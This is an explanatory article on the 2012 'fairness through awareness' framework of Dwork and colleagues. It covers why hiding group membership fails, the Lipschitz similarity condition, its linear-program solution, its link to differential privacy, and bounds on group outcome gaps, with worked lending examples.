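# Fairness through awareness: the 2012 principle of Dwork and colleagues, and how far it can remedy a biased classifier

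## Why not make a classifier fair by hiding group membership from it?

Fairness through awareness is a computer science framework for preventing discrimination by automated decision rules. It mainly requires that people who are alike for the purpose of a decision get nearly the same treatment, with a public measure of who is alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), five computer scientists at Microsoft, IBM and the University of Toronto, proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which later writers usually date to 2012. They contrasted it with a much simpler idea, which most people think of first, that decisions can't depend on attributes such as race and sex if those are removed from the data.

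Dwork and colleagues take their main example from 2010 newspaper reports on online advertising. The tracking network x+1 collected people's browsing histories, locations and shopping habits, and used them to sort each visitor to a website into one of 66 market segments. One segment, "White Picket Fences", consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The bank Capital One then chose which credit card and terms to show each visitor. This raised concerns about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers.

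The sorting rule in this story is a classifier, a rule that assigns each person an outcome or a probability for each outcome. Its features are the facts it uses, such as a visitor's location or purchases. Most classifiers today are trained on past cases, each with a label, which is the recorded outcome the classifier is trained to match (whether an earlier customer repaid, for example). Engineers sometimes call the classifier's output a label too, but below the word means only the recorded outcome. A protected group is one whose members should be free from discrimination. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, list race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth among the categories that US law recognises.

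Fairness through blindness, often called fairness through unawareness, means removing group membership from a classifier's inputs and expecting the classifier to be fair as a result. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) defines it formally. If x is everything else in a person's file and 0 or 1 marks the person's group, the classifier c must satisfy c(x, 0) = c(x, 1) for every x, so two applicants who differ only in group get the same answer. The rule is appealing because anyone can check it by reading the list of inputs, and nobody has to decide what the groups are owed. It also suits the US Supreme Court, which has grown hostile to racial classification even when it is used to promote fairness, as Stanford HAI's *A Legal Approach to “Affirmative Algorithms”* (2020) describes.

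### Proxies

The first problem with hiding group membership is that other features, alone or in combination, can reveal it. Such features are proxies; Dwork and colleagues call them redundant encodings. The usual example is address. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a lender trains a model on loan records without names or races. The model learns to rely on ZIP code, which predicts repayment well. Because of housing segregation, ZIP code also tracks race, so the lender may turn away much the same Black borrowers as if it had used race directly.

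An engineer could spot a ZIP code and delete it, but combinations of weak proxies are harder to deal with. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. That correlation is far too small to identify anyone's sex, but many such correlations together can. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, with the averages a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing membership from this feature alone succeeds 52% of the time. With n independent features of the same kind, the best guess succeeds with probability Φ(0.05 × √n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 69% for a hundred features and 94% for a thousand. Real features usually overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but a browsing history can hold thousands of features.

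Deleting a column therefore accomplishes little. If a classifier relied on sex and an engineer removes sex from the data, the retrained classifier will tend to reconstruct it from what remains. *Classification* describes the result as an essentially equivalent classifier. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. Amazon discarded a résumé-reviewing system that had no information about applicants' sex. According to Stanford HAI, the system marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges because the company had hired few engineers from them. Dwork and colleagues cite a "somewhat informal" study of Facebook that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own entries would almost surely not have prevented the prediction.

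US regulators deliberately use the same leak. Lenders often have no record of their customers' race, because collecting it is illegal or impractical. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) describes how analysts checking for unfair lending estimate race from surname and address. They may use the estimates to look for disparities, but nobody may use them to decide on a loan. Another drawback of blindness, then, is that an institution without membership data has to guess whether its decisions fall harder on one group.

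Leaving race out does not guarantee equal error rates either. COMPAS, a score that many US states and localities use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, does not take race as an input. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. This gap does not prove that proxies for race were at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, and that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with that property can't also have equal error rates.

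### Errors that come from not looking

A classifier sometimes goes wrong because group membership is hidden from it. This problem shaped the 2012 framework more than the better-known problem of proxies did. In a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork illustrated the problem of hidden membership with students. Imagine a minority that steers its smart students towards maths and science, and a much larger majority that steers them towards finance. A quick-and-dirty rule for finding smart students would select people who study finance. The rule would be right about most people, since most belong to the majority, but it would miss the minority's best students because studying finance doesn't indicate the same thing in both groups. That is unfair to those students and a loss to whoever is looking for talent.

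*Protecting the Protected Group* contains a lending example of the same kind, in which blindness hurts everybody. In a version with made-up numbers, two groups are equally large, half of each group has a certain feature, and the bank breaks even if 75% of its borrowers repay. In group A, 90% of people with the feature repay, and 30% of people without it. In group B, the rates are reversed. A bank that knows which group each person belongs to lends to half of each group and makes money. A blind bank finds a 60% repayment rate both with and without the feature, so it lends to no one.

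In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey data on 18,000 US adults to compare a model of diabetes risk that included race and ethnicity with a blind model that left them out. They assumed that screening is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 1.5%. The blind model underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated that of White patients. For example, it gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, so the patient isn't screened, although Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes at a rate close to 2%. It gives a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, so the patient is screened, although the true rate is 1.3%. Overall, under the blind model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9%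 of White patients would undergo one that isn't worthwhile. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to keep race out of diagnosis, such as guarding against biological determinism, but they object that doing so harms patients in every group.

Apart from race and ethnicity, these estimates used age and body mass index. With so few features, there is almost no proxy for ethnicity, so leaving it out removes that information and makes the estimates less accurate. A long browsing history contains enough proxies that leaving out group membership hides almost nothing. A classifier can presumably also fall between these cases, with proxies good enough to put a group at a disadvantage but too crude to judge its members properly.

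### What a hostile vendor can do

The cases so far involve no intent to harm, but Dwork and colleagues also wanted to protect against deliberate discrimination. An appendix to their paper lists the practices they had in mind. The most direct is explicit discrimination, which means testing for group membership and giving members a worse outcome. Discrimination by proxy replaces that test with one that is equivalent in practice. In redlining, its best-known form, a bank arbitrarily denies or limits services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. A looser variant cuts off any segment of the population in which the protected group is over-represented, even where the group is not a majority.

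The last two are more devious. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a company deliberately picks members of a group who are likely to do badly, so that their record seems to justify turning the group away later. A careless company that picks members at random can build the same bad record by accident. In reverse tokenism, the bank turns down one obviously excellent applicant from outside the group, then points to that person whenever a rejected member alleges discrimination.

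Blindness stops the first practice on this list. Good proxies, or a single sacrificed applicant, are enough for the rest.

### The answer of Dwork and colleagues

With such tricks in mind, Dwork and colleagues divide the work between a trusted data owner, which holds the information about people and classifies them, and an untrusted vendor, which wants the classifications and states which outcomes it would prefer for whom. In the advertising case, the tracking network is the data owner and Capital One is the vendor. Trusting the network is generous, since vendors are its paying customers, and the protection depends on the data owner being honest.

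Fairness through awareness constrains the data owner with a similarity metric, which gives each pair of people a number for how different they are for the task at hand. A regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and either way it is public and open to argument. The data owner must give any two people chances of each outcome that differ by no more than their distance allows, a requirement called the Lipschitz condition. The condition applies to chances because the classifier may choose outcomes at random, so two nearly identical visitors might see the better credit card with probabilities of 70% and 68%. Within that limit the vendor gets whatever classifier serves it best, and one advertiser can pursue people with good credit while another pursues people with poor credit under the same metric. Proxies for group membership can't change the chances of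 two visitors at distance zero relative to each other, because both must get the same chance of seeing the better card, whatever their browsing histories reveal. This requires a metric that compares people correctly across groups, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying the assumption that such a metric is available among the hardest parts of their framework.

The metric constrains how a classifier treats pairs of people, whereas the best-known alternatives compare whole groups. Statistical parity requires that each group receive each outcome at the same rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity, which requires that people who merit the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay, receive it at the same rate in every group. Hiding group membership from a classifier does not guarantee that it meets either requirement.

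### Two meanings of "awareness"

Dwork and colleagues assume a metric that gives the distance between individuals, and they call this assumption "the source of 'awareness' in the title" of their 2012 paper. Dwork described the word to Quanta Magazine as "cross-cultural awareness". In her example, someone who understands both cultures will place the minority's maths student close to the majority's finance student. The two explanations fit together because knowledge about the groups goes into the metric, which then limits the classifier. The classifier itself need not receive group membership. Dwork and colleagues note that their approach can also be used to evaluate a classifier when fairness is defined using data the classifier never had.

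Many later writers use "fairness through awareness" differently, to mean taking group membership into account. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, used the phrase this way when he told Stanford HAI that it is hard to be fair without being aware of an algorithm's "potential impact on different subgroups". Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, looked for its legal grounds. A law faculty page at Stetson University defines it as actively using variables like race or sex. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, cite the 2012 paper among works that consider sensitive attributes explicitly, "e.g., as an input feature". They use their own term, "difference awareness", to mean a language model's ability to treat groups differently where the facts or a stated value call for it, as with the US draft, which applies to men and not to women. *Do LLMs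 Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses the term the same way.

In what follows, "fairness through awareness" refers to the 2012 framework, and "awareness of bias" to the knowledge that a classifier serves some group worse. Having one does not bring the other. A bank may know that its classifier serves some group worse, but knowing this does not change the classifier's decisions. An engineer may add race to the inputs, which can correct errors like those in the diabetes model but also makes explicit discrimination possible. Neither step limits how differently the classifier may treat two similar people. A metric does set such a limit, but if the people who draw it up know nothing about the minority's culture, its measure of how similar the maths student is to other people will be wrong.

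## What exactly does "treat similar people similarly" require?

Dwork and colleagues build the requirement from four objects. V is the set of people awaiting a decision, and A is the set of possible outcomes. In the simplest case A has two members, such as accepting and refusing a loan application. In the advertising example it has 66, one for each market segment. The classifier M gives each person x a list of probabilities, Mx, with one probability for each outcome in A. The data owner decides x's case by drawing an outcome at random according to Mx. The similarity metric d gives the distance d(x, y) between two people x and y.

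The Lipschitz condition connects the four:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y in V.

Here D is some measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Later papers often include this multiple explicitly. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, put a constant c in front of d(x, y), and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) counts a model as individually fair if the constant is at most one. The 2012 condition has no separate constant, so whoever sets the scale of the metric also decides how strict the condition is.

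The condition applies to every pair of people, so good treatment of most pairs can't make up for bad treatment of one. It requires similar people to get similar chances, but it also allows very different people to get the same chances.

Dwork and colleagues require only that the distance d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between any person and themselves. They don't require the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so d need not be a metric in the strict mathematical sense. The measure D does obey that rule. If one person is at distance 0.1 from a second, who is at distance 0.3 from a third, then the chances of the first and third can differ by at most 0.4, even if the distance d between them is 0.9. A long row of people who each differ slightly from the next can therefore require the first and last to be treated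 more similarly than anyone intended.

### Two ways to compare chances

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The more familiar is total variation, also called statistical distance. For two lists of probabilities P and Q,

Dtv(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all outcomes a of |P(a) − Q(a)|.

The distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of outcomes under P and Q. With only two outcomes, it is the difference between the two people's chances of acceptance. If two visitors have 70% and 68% chances of seeing the better credit card, the distance is 0.02.

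The other choice, the relative ℓ∞ metric, compares ratios:

D∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of |ln(P(a)/Q(a))|.

Under this measure, the condition allows one person's probability of any outcome to be at most exp(d(x, y)) times the other person's. The same two visitors have a 70% and a 68% chance of seeing the card, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.029. Their chances of not seeing it are 30% and 32%, which give 0.065, and the distance is the larger of the two numbers. The two measures differ widely when an outcome is rare. If one person has a 2% chance of facing a fraud investigation and another has a 0.1% chance, their total variation distance is 0.019, about the same as for the two visitors, but their relative distance is ln 20, or about 3.

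Total variation never exceeds 1, so a distance of 1 or more in the metric places no limit on how differently two people can be treated. The metric must therefore range from near 0 for similar people to near 1 for very different ones, which Dwork and colleagues regard as a weakness. The relative measure has no maximum. People are similar if their distance is well below 1, and the limit loosens gradually as the distance grows. The relative measure also seems better for rare and serious outcomes, where a twentyfold difference in risk matters even though both risks are small.

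However, the relative distance is infinite if only one of two probabilities is zero, as Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014) explain in *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, where they use the same measure for a different purpose. A bank that never lends to one applicant therefore cannot lend to anyone at a finite distance from that applicant. Total variation suits decisions in which some people should have no chance of an outcome.

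The relative measure is also the stricter of the two. Dwork and colleagues note that Dtv ≤ 1 − exp(−D∞) ≤ D∞, so a classifier that meets the condition under the relative measure also meets it under total variation with the same metric, but one that meets it under total variation may fail it under the relative measure.

### Why the classifier has to use chance

A deterministic rule, which always gives the same person the same outcome, is nearly useless under the Lipschitz condition. If two people are certain to get different outcomes, the total variation distance between their outcome distributions is 1, the maximum, so a deterministic rule must give the same outcome to any two people whom the metric places closer than 1. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara apply for a loan, and the metric puts Ann and Ben at distance 0.1, Ben and Cara at 0.3, and Ann and Cara at 0.4. A lender that wants to accept Ann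 and Ben but not Cara can't do so with a deterministic rule, which must accept all three or refuse all three. An ordinary credit-score cutoff violates the condition because it gives different outcomes to people just above and just below it. With random decisions, the chance of acceptance can fall gradually from one person to the next.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, proved a more general result for people whose features can vary continuously. If an institution picks at random from a finite list of deterministic classifiers, it can't meet the condition exactly unless every classifier on the list treats everyone alike. Otherwise, some pair of nearly identical people will receive different decisions with a probability of about one divided by the length of the list.

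Wu and colleagues point out that under a lottery, the same person may get a different answer on a second application, which conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness, and that people who can apply repeatedly will eventually benefit from an error. They studied how to replace the repeated lottery with a rule that the institution draws at random once and then keeps. The simplest method is to draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and accept everyone whose probability of acceptance is at least that high. The chance that two people get different answers then equals the difference between their probabilities.

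That property is worth having because the Lipschitz condition doesn't guarantee it. Suppose Ann's probability is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.3. With one shared threshold, they get different answers 10% of the time. With a separate draw for each, that rises to 46% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3). Both methods meet the condition, because it limits each person's probability but not how one person's draw relates to another's. An earlier method by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan in effect gave each person a separate threshold. Wu and colleagues proved that this method can treat every pair in a population differently about half the time, even if the original probabilities were almost equal.

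The shared threshold makes everyone's result depend on one random draw, so the total number of acceptances can vary widely. Wu and colleagues therefore also built a compromise that keeps the total steadier, using hash functions that tend to put similar people in the same bucket. If the original classifier met the condition, the probability that two people get different answers is at most 1.5 times the distance between them, plus a small constant.

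### The vendor's best fair classifier

The vendor states its preferences as a loss L(x, a) for each person x and outcome a. The data owner then looks for the classifier with the lowest expected loss:

minimise the average over x in V of the sum over a in A of Mx(a) × L(x, a),

subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y, where each Mx is a list of probabilities that add up to one.

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Computers can solve such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. The unknowns are the probabilities Mx(a), one for each person and outcome, and the expected loss is a weighted sum of them. Under the relative measure, the condition becomes Mx(a) ≤ exp(d(x, y)) × My(a), which is linear because the metric is fixed in advance, so exp(d(x, y)) is a constant. Total variation contains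 absolute values, which aren't linear, so the standard approach is to add a helper variable for each pair of people and each outcome, and require it to be at least as large as Mx(a) − My(a) and My(a) − Mx(a). Either way, the number of constraints is roughly |V|² × |A|, the square of the number of people times the number of outcomes.

The example of the three loan applicants can be solved by hand. Let D be total variation, and suppose the lender loses 1 if it refuses Ann, 1 if it refuses Ben and 3 if it accepts Cara. If it accepts Ann, Ben and Cara with probabilities p, q and r, its expected loss is (1 − p) + (1 − q) + 3r. The condition requires p ≤ r + 0.4 and q ≤ r + 0.3, so the loss is at least 2 − (2r + 0.7) + 3r, which is 1.3 + r. This lower bound is smallest when r is zero.

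| Rule | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice without the condition | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rule under the condition | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Accept everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The loss of 1.3 is made up of 0.6 for Ann and 0.7 for Ben, in each case one minus the distance to Cara. The lender wants Ann as a borrower but refuses her 60% of the time because she resembles someone it doesn't want. Cara gains nothing from the resemblance. But if accepting Cara added 1.5 to the loss instead of 3, the best rule would accept Ann always, Ben with probability 0.9 and Cara with probability 0.6, for a total loss of 1.0. With the same metric, the condition can therefore lower the good applicants' chances of acceptance or raise the doubtful one's, depending on the lender's losses.

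The relative measure gives a harsher result with these distances. Ann's chance can be at most 1.49 times Cara's, and Ben's at most 1.35 times Cara's. For each unit of probability that the lender gives Cara, it loses 3 and can recover at most 2.84 from the other two, so its best option is to refuse everyone. The result depends partly on scale, since distances below 1 count as close under the relative measure. If all the distances were five times larger, the best rule would accept Ann with probability 0.89, Ben with 0.82 and Cara with 0.18, at a loss of 0.84. If a regulator publishes a metric without specifying which measure to use with it, most of the decision is still open.

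### Large populations

Polynomial size can still be very large. With a million visitors and 66 market segments, the relative measure leads to about 66 trillion constraints.

Bordenabe and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with essentially the same linear program. To protect people who use location services, their method has the phone report a false location, drawn at random so that two nearby places have similar chances of producing any given report. The program minimises the average distance between the true and the reported place. Because the outcomes are the places themselves, the number of constraints is the cube of the number of places. The researchers kept the constraints for only some pairs, chosen so that a path through the kept pairs is never much longer than the direct distance. If the kept constraints are made slightly tighter, the chain effect described above ensures that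 the remaining pairs meet their original constraints too. For points on a map, this reduces the number of constraints from cubic to quadratic and preserves the privacy guarantee, but makes the service somewhat less useful. Whether it would help as much with a similarity metric depends on the metric, since people may be compared on dozens of traits, while points on a map have only two coordinates.

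Other researchers weaken the condition itself. Zhao and Ng call constraints on every pair overly restrictive in practice, because a few awkward comparisons can force large changes to the whole classifier. A common remedy is to constrain only pairs within some radius of each other. How much this loosens the condition depends on whether chains of closer pairs still imply the dropped constraints. In the loan example, a radius of 0.3 drops the constraint between Ann and Cara but changes nothing, because the constraints between Ann and Ben and between Ben and Cara imply it. A radius of 0.2 leaves only the constraint between Ann and Ben, so the lender can accept both of them and refuse Cara without any loss.

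Zhao and Ng compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. This gives each individual a score for how far they are out of line with their neighbours, whereas the pairwise condition only identifies pairs in conflict. The score can also hide conflicts. If someone has a probability of 0.5 and their two equally close neighbours have 0 and 1, they match the average exactly but differ from each neighbour by half the scale. Zhao and Ng acknowledge that such differences can cancel, and they present their score as a relaxation of the pairwise condition, not a replacement for it.

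*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) loosens the pairwise condition slightly, allowing two people's chances to differ by up to the distance between them plus a small constant τ. The linear program assumes that V lists the actual people to classify, and extending the result to people who aren't on the list raises further problems.

### What always complies, and what survives later processing

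The linear program always has a solution. A constant classifier gives everybody the same chances, so the distance between any two people's chances is zero, and the classifier complies with any metric and either measure. The data owner might refuse everyone, accept everyone, or accept each person with the same probability. If the metric puts every pair of people at distance zero, only a constant classifier complies. A guaranteed solution is convenient mathematically, and it means that no vendor can claim compliance is impossible, but a rule that complies by refusing everybody also raises an obvious moral objection.

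The guarantee still holds after what Dwork and colleagues call post-processing. If M satisfies the condition and someone then converts its outcomes into other outcomes, using the same rule for everyone, the combined classifier also satisfies the condition, whether or not the rule is random. Suppose a bank shows its premium card to visitors in segments 3, 8 and 20. A visitor's chance of seeing the card is their chance of landing in one of those segments, and two visitors' chances of landing in any set of segments already differ by no more than their distance allows. A random rule is a random choice among deterministic rules, and averaging over them can't widen the gap.

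In the advertising example, the tracking network can therefore assign segments fairly and leave Capital One free to decide what each segment sees. This works only if the bank's rule uses nothing about the visitor except the segment. If the bank recognises a visitor from its own records and adjusts the offer, the network's fair assignment no longer guarantees fair treatment. The idea comes from differential privacy, where the same condition applies. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, state that later processing preserves a privacy guarantee as long as it does not use the original data.

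### Differential privacy as a special case

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Dwork and other researchers introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it for its 2020 data. The usual method is to add a calibrated amount of random noise to each answer. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, the probability of any set of answers from one database is at most exp(ε) times its probability from the other. A small ε means strong privacy, because an observer can hardly tell from the answer whether a given person's record was in the database.

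Dwork and colleagues point out that differential privacy is the Lipschitz condition under the relative measure, with databases in place of people. V is the set of all possible databases, A is the set of possible answers, and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records in which they differ. The definition of differential privacy covers only databases that differ in a single record, but it implies the condition for all the others. As Fioretto and colleagues show, one can turn any database into another by changing one record at a time, and each change multiplies the permitted ratio by exp(ε). After k changes, the ratio is at most exp(kε), which is the limit the Lipschitz condition sets for a distance of kε. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities of any given answer from two databases that differ in three records differ by a factor of at most 1.35.

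The vendor also corresponds to an analyst who queries a private database. The analyst wants an answer close to the truth and loses more the further off it is, much as the vendor wants to classify each person accurately.

A bank can train its model with differential privacy and still be unfair, treating two nearly identical applicants in opposite ways. The privacy guarantee compares databases with and without a given record, not one applicant with another. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) lists the link to individual fairness as one reason to consider privacy and fairness aligned, but it also describes another line of research, mostly about fairness between groups, in which the two conflict.

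Fioretto and colleagues show that privacy losses add up when several procedures use the same data. Differences in how two people are treated can add up in the same way. If ten advertisers classify the same two visitors with separate draws, each under the relative measure and the same metric, the combined results for the visitors may differ by ten times their distance. For two people at distance 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence of ten offers could differ by a factor of 2.7, although no single advertiser has broken the condition.

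### The exponential mechanism

The linear program finds the lowest possible loss in each case, but it doesn't show how large that loss will be in general. To estimate this, Dwork and colleagues used the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar devised for differential privacy in 2007. They applied it to a special setting in which the outcomes are the people in V. The mechanism draws a random stand-in for each person, and the vendor treats the person as it would have treated the stand-in. The loss is the distance between the two. Without the fairness requirement, everyone would be their own stand-in and the loss would be zero.

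In the 2012 paper, the probability that x gets y as a stand-in is proportional to exp(−d(x, y)), so people closer to x are more likely to be chosen. Calculating these probabilities takes much less work than solving the linear program, because it requires only the distances from x to everybody else.

Dwork and colleagues state that the formula meets the Lipschitz condition under the relative measure, but in general it guarantees only that the difference is at most twice the permitted distance. The three loan applicants are a counterexample. The formula makes Cara her own stand-in with probability 0.415 and Ben's with probability 0.280. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.39, which exceeds the distance of 0.3 between Ben and Cara. This happens because the formula divides by a total to make the probabilities add up to one. That total differs between Ben and Cara, which can contribute a second factor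 as large as the first. The version that Fioretto and colleagues give restores the guarantee with an extra 2 in the denominator of the exponent, which here means using exp(−d(x, y)/2). This changes the constants in the results below but not their general form.

Even the corrected mechanism does badly for three people who are so close together. If the lender accepts whenever the stand-in is Ann or Ben, Ann is accepted with probability 0.70, Ben with 0.69 and Cara with 0.63. The total loss is about 2.5, more than the loss from refusing everyone. The mechanism hardly distinguishes between people at distances well below 1, and it doesn't account for the high loss from accepting Cara. It is meant for populations spread over much larger distances.

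### What fairness costs

How well the mechanism works in such a population depends on the population's doubling dimension, which measures how quickly the number of people within a given distance of someone can grow as that distance increases. The doubling dimension is at most k if, for any person and any radius R, everyone within R of that person can be covered by 2^k groups, each within radius R/2 of some centre. On a line, two half-size intervals cover any interval, so the dimension is 1. In a plane, seven half-size discs cover a disc, which gives about 2.8. A metric based only on a credit score has dimension 1, and one that compares people on many unrelated traits can have a high dimension.

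Dwork and colleagues proved that if the doubling dimension k is bounded and no two people are extremely close together, the average distance between a person and their stand-in stays below a constant, however many people there are. The number of candidates within distance r grows roughly like r to a power proportional to k, while the weight of each candidate shrinks like exp(−r). The weights eventually shrink faster than the number of candidates grows, so distant stand-ins contribute little to the average. The assumption that no two people are extremely close matters little, since one can merge near-duplicates with only a small extra loss.

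The constant can be enormous, though. It contains the factorial (m + 2)!, where m is proportional to k, and this factor alone grows from 6 to about 479 million as m goes from 1 to 10. A bound that large is useful only if the distances in the population are even larger.

They also proved a lower bound on the average loss for every classifier that meets the condition in this setting, not just the exponential mechanism. For each k, there are populations with a doubling dimension proportional to k in which the average loss is at least proportional to k. The argument places people at random on a high-dimensional sphere, so that a typical person has about 4^k others within distance k, all far from one another. If the average loss were small, most of these neighbours would usually get stand-ins close to themselves. By the Lipschitz condition, the person in the middle would then get a stand-in near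 each such neighbour with a probability of at least about exp(−k). There are about 4^k neighbours and 4 is larger than e, so for large k these probabilities would add up to more than one, which is impossible.

The worst-case loss from requiring fairness therefore grows at least linearly with the dimension, while the proven upper bound grows at least exponentially. Dwork and colleagues left open whether the upper bound can be lowered. In both results, the size of the population has little effect. A national lender need not lose more per applicant than a local one, if the same kind of metric applies. But the loss can grow with the number of independent ways in which people can differ, so trying to make a metric fairer by taking more of each person's circumstances into account may increase the loss.

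These bounds apply to stand-ins and the relative measure, and an actual vendor may do much better or worse. The fairness constraint adds to a vendor's loss only when the vendor wants to distinguish sharply between people whom the metric places close together. Suppose applicants' credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a lender loses 1 for every refusal above 0.5 and for every acceptance below it. Let the distance between two applicants be λ times the difference between their scores, with λ at least 1, and let D be total variation. The best fair rule raises the chance of acceptance steadily from 0 to 1 over a band of width 1/λ around the cutoff, and the average loss per applicant is 1/(4λ). With λ = 1 this is 0.25, half of what the lender would lose by refusing everyone. With λ = 10 it is 0.025, and only applicants with scores between 0.45 and 0.55 are accepted or refused by lottery.

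## Does treating individuals alike make outcomes equal between groups?

The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a classifier may treat two people, but it does not require equal outcome rates between groups. A lender can satisfy it and still accept a much smaller share of one group than of another. Statistical parity would fix this by requiring equal rates. Under exact parity, the protected group and everybody else receive each outcome at the same rate, so a person's outcome alone gives no clue to whether they belong to the protected group, however many proxies the data contain. But Dwork and colleagues rejected parity as a general definition of fairness, because a vendor can achieve it while treating individuals badly.

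### Equal rates and wronged individuals

One of their examples is an earlier version of Dwork's story about students, in which the minority's best students go into science and engineering and the majority's best go into finance. Suppose half the students in each group study finance, and an employer hires only finance students, at the same rate from each group. Parity holds exactly, but the employer is hiring from the stronger half of the majority and the weaker half of the minority. Dwork and colleagues call this reduced utility because the employer loses as well as the students.

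Parity doesn't rule out the self-fulfilling prophecy either, because a company can pick enough people from S to satisfy it while deliberately choosing weak candidates. The law scholar Tal Zarsky told Dwork and colleagues about a milder variant, in which auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest, who might compete for the job.

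Subset targeting works because parity for S does not imply parity for subsets of S. An advertiser can show a product equally often to both groups, but choose members of S who are likely to want it and outsiders who almost certainly don't. Nearly all the clicks then come from S. The same method can exclude people. Suppose HIV-positive people are the protected group and 5% of them have AIDS. An advertiser that turns away everyone with AIDS, plus a random 5% of HIV-negative people, satisfies parity for HIV status and loses little other business.

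These examples count against statistical parity, but not against every measure that compares groups. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, considers an algorithm that swaps the scores of many qualified members of S with those of unqualified members. The group's average score stays the same, but its error rates change, and comparing them with T's would expose the swap. But this comparison requires knowing who was qualified. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot tell from its records which members of S it wrongly refused.

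### How large a gap the condition allows

Dwork and colleagues asked how far apart the rates of two groups can be if the classifier does satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The answer depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups. Picture S as a pile of earth spread over the positions its members occupy under the metric, and T as another pile of the same total size. The Earthmover distance is the least average distance over which one must carry the earth to turn the first pile into the second. Formally, it is

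d_EM(S, T) = the minimum of the sum over all x and y of h(x, y) × d(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the amount carried from x to y. The amounts leaving each x must add up to S's share at x, and those arriving at each y must add up to T's share at y.

The theorem applies to total variation and a metric that obeys the triangle inequality. Under these conditions, no Lipschitz classifier can give S and T an outcome at rates that differ by more than d_EM(S, T). If no two people are more than 1 apart, some Lipschitz classifier reaches this limit. The result also covers classifiers with many outcomes, because treating all the outcomes that S receives more often than T as a single outcome leaves the gap unchanged.

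Suppose credit scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the distance between two people is the difference between their scores. In group S, half the people score 0 and half score 0.5. In group T, half score 0.5 and half score 1. Raising every score in S by 0.5 gives it the same distribution as T, and no other way of matching them requires a smaller average change, so the Earthmover distance is 0.5. A lender that accepts people with a probability equal to their score satisfies the condition. It accepts 25% of S and 75% of T, and this gap of 50 percentage points is the largest the theorem allows.

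The upper limit can be proved by pairing members of S with members of T so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, splitting people into fractions where necessary. This smallest average is the Earthmover distance. Within each pair, the chances of acceptance differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most the Earthmover distance.

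Dwork and colleagues instead used linear programming duality, which also shows that some classifier reaches the limit. Finding the classifier with the largest gap and finding the cheapest way to move the earth are both linear programs. Each chance of acceptance can be treated as the price of earth at that position. The Lipschitz condition keeps any two prices from differing by more than the cost of carrying earth between them, so a trader who buys earth arranged as S's pile and sells it arranged as T's can't earn more than the carriage costs. By duality, there are prices at which the trader earns exactly the lowest carriage cost. Adding the same amount to every price leaves the earnings unchanged, so the lowest price can be set at 0. If no distance exceeds 1, the highest price is then at most 1, and all the prices are valid probabilities.

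The relative measure is stricter, so the same upper limit applies, but Dwork and colleagues found no exact formula and left the question open. In the example, the largest gap under the relative measure is only about 0.20. A lender reaches it by accepting people who score 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities of about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70.

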